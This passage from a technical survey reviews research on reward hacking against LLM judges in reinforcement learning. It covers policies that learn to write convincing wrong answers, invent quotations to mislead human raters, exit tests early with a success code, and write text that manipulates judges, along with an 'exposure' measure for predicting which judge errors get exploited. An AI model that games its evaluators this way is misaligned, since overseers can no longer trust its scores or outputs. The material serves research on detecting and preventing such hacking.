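This limit is mostly arithmetic, though Zhou calls it a falsifiable prediction. The informative result is that the gap came close to the limit when accuracy was low. This is worrying for research-level proofs, where most attempts may be wrong.

Low accuracy did not always lead to hacking. When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model served as both policy and judge, accuracy stayed near 0.24 in all five runs. The pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three of them and did not rise in the other two.

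### Why agreement among judges did not help

One possible remedy is to ask several judges and accept an answer only if they all accept it. Zhou gave the policy's answers from one training run to judges from three model families, including the policy's own. The other two families had played no part in that training. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
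|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, for comparison | 56.9% | 76.6% |

The panel was barely stricter than the Llama judge alone. Two of the three judges accepted almost everything, so even with independent errors, the three would have jointly accepted 47% of the wrong answers. They tended to make the same errors, which raised the figure to 55%. Averaged over three runs, the joint acceptance rate was 65%.

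The panel also did poorly on correct answers, accepting only about 64% of them after training. If 20% of all answers were correct, about 22% of those that passed all three judges would be correct, hardly better than choosing at random.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, a policy that learns to write plausible wrong answers will raise every judge's false-positive rate at once. Taking a majority vote or requiring unanimity changes the threshold for accepting an answer, but not what the judges respond to. The argument wouldn't apply to a panel in which one judge checks something else, for example by recalculating each sum.

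When the panel was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. Optimizing against the three judges evidently made the errors more convincing in general.

### Answering before judging

When told to solve the problem itself and reject an answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers in the 128-question subset. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

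If the judge solves each problem independently, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, however plausible the policy's answers become. This judge solved 93% of the problems when it did not see the policy's answer, so the limit was 7%. The actual false-positive rate of 71.9% was strong evidence that seeing the answer had influenced the judge. The original scoring format may have added to the problem, since it put the score before the explanation and probably left the judge little chance to work through the problem first.

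Completely hiding the policy's answer from the judge worked about equally well. The judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones on the full test set, both before and after the policy had trained against the original judge. When Zhou used this blind version as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented hacking, but the policy did not become more accurate at mathematics.

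The method depends on a judge that can solve the problem. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge and the policy were the same model, but the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy only 20% because the policy wasn't allowed to reason. When a policy fails because the problems are too hard for it, a copy of that policy won't be much use as an independent solver. For example, in a test on programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge chose one. The table shows how far the judge's pass rate for the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate.

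| Judge | Ordinary judging | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B (same as the policy) | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

The small judge got worse when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The larger judge improved, but much less than it did in mathematics.

Zhou's method also needs a short answer that a program can match. Proofs and research reports don't have one, and a judge's own proof or report would have the same weaknesses as the long reference answers described earlier. Zhou leaves such open-ended answers to future work and suggests that judges might commit to a rubric or a set of tests in advance. Rubrics also have exploitable errors, which are covered later.

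### When people are the judges

People can accept convincing errors too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter policies to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and to write programs. People checked outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

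For the stories, the researchers tried two learned rewards, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The false-positive rates in the table come from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

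| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific judge | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general judge | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained policies invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on those from before training, so carelessness does not explain their errors.

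But the story experiments had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely do better than guess, and the judge, which never saw the story, could only reward arguments that sounded right.

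Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general judge, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the judge's score rose with it. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the judge's score rose. Missing information explains most of the failure to learn, but the choice of model or prompt also seems to have affected the hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two settings. In the programming task, the code had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

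Wen's team replied that such truncation is common in practice and that people with limited time can't check long sources either. Their reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. The second point has some merit, since a judge of a research report may never open the pages it cites. But the original paper presented its setup as standard training and mentioned neither problem. Its story results are better evidence about judges that lack the information to check an answer than about human feedback in general.

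### Misbehavior beyond the original task

Reward hacking might also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. The models' rewards came from programming tests, not a learned judge, so the result may not apply to a policy that learns to write persuasive but flawed proofs.

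Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They left three loopholes in the tests, one of which let a program exit with a success code before any test had run. Some models learned about the loopholes from the prompt and others from about 70,000 synthetic documents. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misbehavior was uneven. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% to 5.5% of general questions. A comparison model trained without the loopholes also drifted slightly toward misbehavior.

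## Which errors of a judge a policy exploits, and how soon

A policy may exploit only some of a judge's errors. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with judges that compare its answer to a reference. Fine-tuning made one small judge more accurate, but after about 450 training steps the policy learned to fool it with answers that contained no mathematics. The policy never learned to fool the original version, even though that version also accepted many meaningless answers in tests. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to find those errors. Testing a judge alone can't show whether this is true, because it doesn't measure how often a policy produces the answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

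### Counting rewarded errors

Training can reinforce an error only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure. If the policy writes *N* answers per training step, a share *p* of them contain a certain error, and the judge accepts a share *f* of those, then

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

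An error's exposure is the number of rewards per step that it would earn at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 256 proofs per step. In 4% of them it divides by *x* − *y* without justification, and the judge accepts 60% of these, which gives an exposure of 6.1. Another 1.2% leave out a whole case, and the judge accepts 90% of those, which gives 2.8. The policy should learn the unjustified division first, because it earns more than twice as many rewards at the start. Testing the judge alone would make the missing case look more serious, because the judge accepts that error more often.

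### Thirty-six runs with planted errors

Lyu and colleagues tested this with errors much cruder than a gap in a proof. They used 14 known patterns of answers that have no mathematical content and that a program can recognize. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and solved problems with whole-number answers. Most of the judges were already known to accept some of the patterns, even though they could compare each answer with the correct one.

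The untrained policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies. This let them test the same weakness in a judge against policies that produced the matching error at different rates.

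They then measured how often each judge accepted each pattern and how often each starting policy produced it, and recorded their predictions before training. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers that followed it rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five runs it had neither.

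Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate alone in predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The false-positive rate alone ranked such pairs correctly 93.7% of the time.

Planting 14 patterns at once meant replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary contamination would affect. Six other runs used two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had higher exposure and the other had either a higher false-positive rate or a higher production rate. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

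| Pair | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Predicted step | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 82 | Step 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | | |
| 2 | A | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 62 | Step 40 |
| 2 | B | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | | |
| 3 | A | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 84 | Step 60 |
| 3 | B | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | | |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. The researchers trained a policy only if its leading pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the runner-up's and no lower than 2.5. They also dropped one planned pair because resampling the measurements often removed the disagreement it was meant to test. The six correct predictions therefore give little information about close cases.

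### How soon exploitation begins

In the main runs, a pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time it met the definition of exploitation. If the required number is roughly fixed, a pattern with twice the exposure should need about half as many steps. The researchers fitted this curve to the 12 runs:

$$\text{step} \approx \frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

The curve predicts that exploitation will begin around step 44 at an exposure of 6.1 and around step 99 at an exposure of 2.8. In later runs, its prediction intervals contained the actual step in all nine cases where exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit. These intervals are wide, from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. In the six two-pattern runs, exploitation began 27% to 38% earlier than the central prediction.

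The curve also assumes a fixed training recipe. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 runs in which policies could cheat on programming tests. Cheating did not necessarily take over sooner in policies that cheated more often before training. The order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt, the learning rate and chance all affected the timing. Even predictions based on five complete runs of a recipe missed the median onset in other runs of that recipe by 24% on average. A simulator fitted to runs of a smaller model reduced the error to 11%.

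Blocking one error delays exploitation only briefly if another error has almost the same exposure. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any.

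Exposure describes only the start of training, and a different error can dominate by the end. This happened in three of the four two-pattern runs where the other pattern had the higher false-positive rate. As the first error spreads, the average score in each GRPO group approaches that error's acceptance rate. In the example with 256 proofs, once most proofs contain the unjustified division, the judge accepts about 60% of them. The missing case, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, can then become more common if the policy still produces it. In every run where a second pattern spread, that pattern had the higher false-positive rate.

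The untouched policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. Even with a judge that accepted every meaningless answer, its exposure would have been below 0.03, and extrapolating the curve far beyond the data gives about 10,000 steps before exploitation. However, the policy that Huang and colleagues trained reached exploitation in only about 450 steps without any planted errors. Their policy was larger and may have produced meaningless answers more often from the start.

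Lyu's team trained policies against both judges, and the results fit the exposure account. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on only 13% and 37%. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge from all three starting points. It exploited the original from only one, where the planted shares had raised that judge's exposure enough.

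### Why only hard prompts were affected

All of the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which were defined as those the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Easy prompts were those it solved five to seven times. The judges accepted 14.7% of the meaningless answers in both sets, so they were not easier to fool on hard prompts.

The difference comes from GRPO's advantage. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets

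$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The 7 appears because this study divides by the sample standard deviation, which makes advantages slightly smaller than the population standard deviation would. If the judge accepts one of the eight answers, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. A flawed answer that is the only one accepted in its group therefore changes the policy much more than one accepted along with five sound answers.

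At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted error on a hard prompt therefore received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy prompt.

The judge's rejections of an error also affect whether the policy learns it, because the error's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Training reinforces an error with a 60% acceptance rate when the average acceptance rate is 21%, but suppresses it when the average is 65%. On easy prompts, the policy never learned patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. A small gap in acceptance rates similarly explains the one failed prediction in the blocking experiment, where the judge accepted the favored pattern 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary answers 26% of the time.

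The hard and easy sets also drew on different sources of problems in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

### Convincing wrong answers

Policies can also exploit a judge's ordinary mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and saw no reference answer. They gave verdicts without writing out reasoning, and the reward was based on how strongly a judge favored "Yes" over "No". Wang tested 12 policy-judge pairs, with two to four runs each.

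The table shows seven of the pairs. Discrimination is the probability that, before training, the judge scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a wrong one. Depth measures how much the judge's false-positive rate rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If the rate rises from *f*<sub>0</sub> to *f*, this fraction is (*f* − *f*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *f*<sub>0</sub>), and depth is its average over steps 101 to 150. Onset is the step at which the fraction first reached 0.3. Accuracy and acceptance were measured on 200 held-out problems, before training and at step 150.

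| Policy | Judge | Discrimination | Accuracy | Acceptance | Depth | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.98 | 14 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.82 | 17 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.37 | 49 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.67 | 23 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.85 | 17 |
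| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.65 | 23 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.41 | 45 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any pair. The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were mostly fluent, with a flawed plan or an arithmetic slip. In one answer that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, every step was right except the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

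Accuracy may have stayed flat because the training run was too short to teach these policies much with any reward, rather than because of the judge. To check, Wang repeated the recipe with a reward for the correct final answer. On 500 problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) and the smaller policy's by 2.2 points, which chance could explain. The judges are therefore a likely cause of the larger policy's failure to improve, but it's unclear whether they caused the smaller one's. The weakest judge in the table does seem responsible for the smaller policy's drop to 0.09, because the same policy ended at 0.32 with the correct-answer reward.

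The training logs could easily be misread, because accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs. In the four pairs that Wang checked, most of this rise came from the policy sampling its most probable answers more consistently. Accuracy barely changed when the policy always chose the most probable token.

### The judge or the capability gap

Across the 12 pairs, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's discrimination (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies fooled the more discriminating judges less deeply. Within each model family, the larger judge also resisted exploitation better. But size predicted depth poorly across families, since the three judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

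A competing explanation is that how quickly a policy exploits a judge's errors depends on how capable the policy is relative to the judge. In support of this, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that hacking was faster with a weakened judge, although weakening the judge also widened the gap in ability between it and the policy.

Wang planned two comparisons to separate these accounts. In the first, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its 0.5-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over its 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If the gap determined how soon a policy exploits its judge, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one. Instead, depth reached 0.3 at step 17 with the 3-billion-parameter judge and at step 45 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. It reached 0.5, the threshold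 Wang had chosen in advance, at steps 26 and 90. The second comparison gave the same result with smaller differences.

These comparisons are evidence against a simple gap explanation, but the full set of pairs doesn't show whether the gap or the judge's discrimination better explains onset. Wang defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's discrimination minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's log-odds minus one of two constants, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish. The rank correlation with onset was 0.51 for discrimination and 0.15 for the gap, and both intervals included zero.

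Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the policy, but the gap account matters most when the judge is weaker than the policy. The only smaller judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the problems, while the policy solved 61%. It showed no sign of a gap effect, but it came from a different model family, and the comparison judge already accepted almost every wrong answer.

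Evidence from longer texts is also mixed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested judges on creative writing. When judges gave only a verdict, increasing their size kept improving the results of a 4-billion-parameter policy, even after the judges were larger than the policy. When judges reasoned first, writing quality peaked near step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and near step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. A gap effect would produce this difference, but a larger policy may also learn everything faster. The paper doesn't identify a mechanism.

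Exposure suggests that both the policy and the judge matter, but the gap between them need not be the cause. Before training, Zhou calculates a risk score by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate, which is the same product as exposure with all wrong answers counted as one pattern. In Wang's first eight pairs, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with onset, compared with 0.64 for discrimination and 0.57 for the false-positive rate alone, but eight pairs are too few to show that the score is the better predictor. With 64 answers per step, the weakest judge in the table initially accepted about 22 wrong answers per step from the small policy, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about 8.

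### From short answers to long ones

Training can't reinforce an error that never appears, so the basic condition for exposure should also hold for proofs and reports. The thresholds and step counts from small models writing short answers probably won't carry over. A long answer can go wrong in many ways, and many rewards for long answers give partial credit, so the pass-or-fail advantage formula doesn't apply directly.

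Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on longer answers in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical conversations and detailed instructions, with a 27-billion-parameter judge applying a rubric. In each of eight settings, they added a bonus for one superficial feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. The policy exploited six of the eight bonuses, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers suggest that it rarely produced the other two features, and so was rarely rewarded for them, but they did not test this explanation.

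Their results also suggest a factor besides the starting rate. The policy tended to exploit a feature earlier if the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Ordinary training on good answers would make such a feature more common before the policy began to exploit it. This pattern comes from six settings with artificial bonuses, so it is only suggestive for a judge's natural errors.

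Research-level proofs probably resemble the hard prompts, so a flawed proof that gets past a strict verifier would receive a large advantage.

Measuring exposure for such proofs before training would require a lot of human labor. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each measurement and used a program to detect the patterns in them. People needed two and a half hours per proof for *Hard2Verify*, so labeling 4,000 proofs at that rate would take about 10,000 hours. A stronger judge could do much of the labeling, but the count would leave out any error that both judges miss.

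## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers takes much less compute than training a policy with it, so developers usually choose judges by their accuracy on such tests. Judges that reason before giving a verdict tend to score highest. Two studies from 2026 examined whether they also train better policies. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Meta and Yale) found that policies trained with reasoning judges got far higher scores from the gold evaluator than policies trained with non-reasoning judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (SynthLabs and Stanford) found that reasoning judges usually trained worse policies than judges that gave only a verdict.

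### Judges that copied a stronger one

The Meta team's gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. They trained some judges to output only the score. They trained the reasoning judges to reproduce both gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and its score, then used reinforcement learning, which mainly reduced malformed outputs.

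Each judge then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters through GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows how closely seven of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, and how the gold scores of the policies they trained changed. The agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 100 for identical scores and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

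| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, short copied reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, medium copied reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but uneven |
| 4B, full copied reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
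| 8B, full copied reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Every policy trained with a score-only judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not prevent the decline either, nor did a KL penalty.

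Agreement on the fixed test set did not predict these outcomes. The 14-billion-parameter score-only judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained with it collapsed, while those trained with the smaller judge kept improving by the same measure.

The policies trained with full reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their gold scores rose quickly. In all of the roughly 100 Llama policy outputs the researchers checked, the policy had stopped carrying out requests and was writing text that misled the judge into giving a high score. The judge's instructions already warned against answers written to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the instructions did not help.

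The same answers also received inflated scores from GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. In the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% on a set of hard, mostly technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. The policies that started from Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark.

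The late rise is therefore evidence that the reasoning judges shared gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, not that they trained the policy to write better answers. It is unclear whether the smaller gains before step 700 were real.

### Story writing with a verdict-only evaluator

The SynthLabs team's gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gives a verdict without reasoning. The team trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes, and it was right on 79% of new pairs. It then labeled about 21,800 other pairs, which the team used to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the verdict-only judges with supervised learning and the reasoning judges with GRPO. They then used each judge to train a policy with online DPO, in which the judge chose the better of two new stories for each prompt.

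The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size, but the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the verdict-only judge's policy peaked at 961 Elo and the reasoning judge's policy at 803. With that gap, the gold evaluator should prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 71% of the time. Between steps 320 and 460, the reasoning judge's policy fell from 803 to 501 Elo, while its own judge's ratings of it kept rising.

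The next table gives the gap in peak Elo for all eight settings. A positive gap favors the verdict-only judge. The gaps come from a separate set of ratings that compared all the runs with each other, so the figure for the 4-billion-parameter pair differs slightly.

| Policy | Judge | Gap in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
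| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. All eight intervals reflect only uncertainty about the comparisons between stories. Each setting had one training run per type of judge, so another run could give a different gap.

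Larger verdict-only judges produced substantially better policies. In the joint ratings, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. With reasoning judges, the same policy peaked at 1507 when the judge had 8 billion parameters but only 1451 when it had 14 billion. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge reached 1736, so enlarging the policy from 4 to 8 billion parameters helped about as much as enlarging the judge from 4 to 14 billion.

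The researchers also saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training. Its static accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy. This is useful evidence because the two versions have the same size, format and training method, although it is only one comparison.

All these results depend on a gold evaluator that may have odd preferences. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing. The researchers also had a larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the two kinds of policy. It picked the verdict-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

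### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the reasoning judges were trained. The SynthLabs judges were trained with reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also led to hacking in the Meta experiments. The SynthLabs team could not have copied its gold evaluator's reasoning because that evaluator wrote none. It tried imitating the reasoning of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the resulting judge was only 64.7% accurate, compared with 83.2% after GRPO.

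In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest why reinforcement on verdicts may produce a poor judge. They measured how often a judge reached a correct verdict for the wrong reasons, using explanations from Gemini 3 Pro as the standard. On one benchmark, reinforcement on verdicts raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that rested on wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to exploit those wrong reasons.

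Two existing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.7 points of each other on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B gave wrong reasons much more often. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 between a judge's accuracy and the performance of the policy it trained. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also right. This contrast depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. Across the six other judges, whose policies' scores the paper lists, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons still helps predict policy performance, but accuracy looks like a much better predictor than the published figures suggest.

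They also trained judges with a reward for correct reasons. Training a policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge of this kind raised the policy's average on eight benchmarks from 53.9 to 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the judge was rewarded only for its verdict. However, the gain came entirely from the three benchmarks graded by a model. On the five graded by answer keys or programs, the average fell from 57.8 to 57.0 with the judge rewarded for its reasons and to 55.8 with the other judge. Given the Meta result, gains that appear only in a model's grades deserve some suspicion.

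None of this explains why judges without reasoning worked fairly well in the SynthLabs experiments but failed in the Meta ones. The SynthLabs runs may have been too short to show a collapse. They lasted about 460 steps, and the Meta policies wrote at least seven times as many answers over their longest runs. By the end, the policies trained with verdict-only judges had already lost an average of 60 Elo from their peak, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges.

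The algorithm and the task may matter too. Online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two stories, while most of the Meta experiments used the judge's scores in GRPO. Comparing pairs is probably not the main reason for the difference, because the Meta team also tried pairwise judges, and again only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept improving. But that experiment used GRPO and general requests, so DPO or creative writing could still have an effect.

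A more troubling possibility is that both studies favored judges that resembled their gold evaluator. The Meta team's evaluator reasoned, and the judges that copied its reasoning performed better. The SynthLabs evaluator gave only verdicts, as did the judges that performed better in that study. If a judge and a gold evaluator make the same errors, a policy that exploits those errors appears to improve by both measures. The Meta team saw this happen. The SynthLabs team raises a similar possibility about its own results but did not test it. Having people compare the stories would help settle the question.

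### Separating the policy's own answers

Static accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a judge can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy very slowly. The missing property is reward variance, which measures how far apart the judge's scores are for answers that the policy is likely to write:

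$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose a policy writes four proofs, A to D, in order from worst to best, and two judges score them:

| Judge | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scores | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Wide scores | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 5 of 6 | 0.085 |

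The basic policy-gradient update weights each proof by its score minus the average score. For the best proof, this weight is 0.015 with the narrow judge and 0.40 with the wide one. The wide judge ranks B and C in the wrong order, but training with it raises the probability of the best proof about 27 times as strongly.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the two advantages almost equal (1.34 and 1.37) but also magnifies any noise in the narrow judge's scores.

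Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time to improve the policy by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so reducing the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. They also construct an extreme case in which a judge that ranks almost every pair wrongly trains a policy faster than a perfectly accurate judge does, because the inaccurate judge scores one good answer much higher than all the others. These results assume exact gradients, and the extreme case also assumes a policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately.

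The variance of the scores depends on the policy as well as the judge. A judge that checks only whether a proof reaches its conclusion can distinguish between a weak policy's attempts, because some of them stop halfway. A strong policy's proofs all reach the conclusion, including the one with the unjustified division by *x* − *y*, so the judge gives them nearly identical scores. The best judge for one policy may therefore be nearly useless for another.

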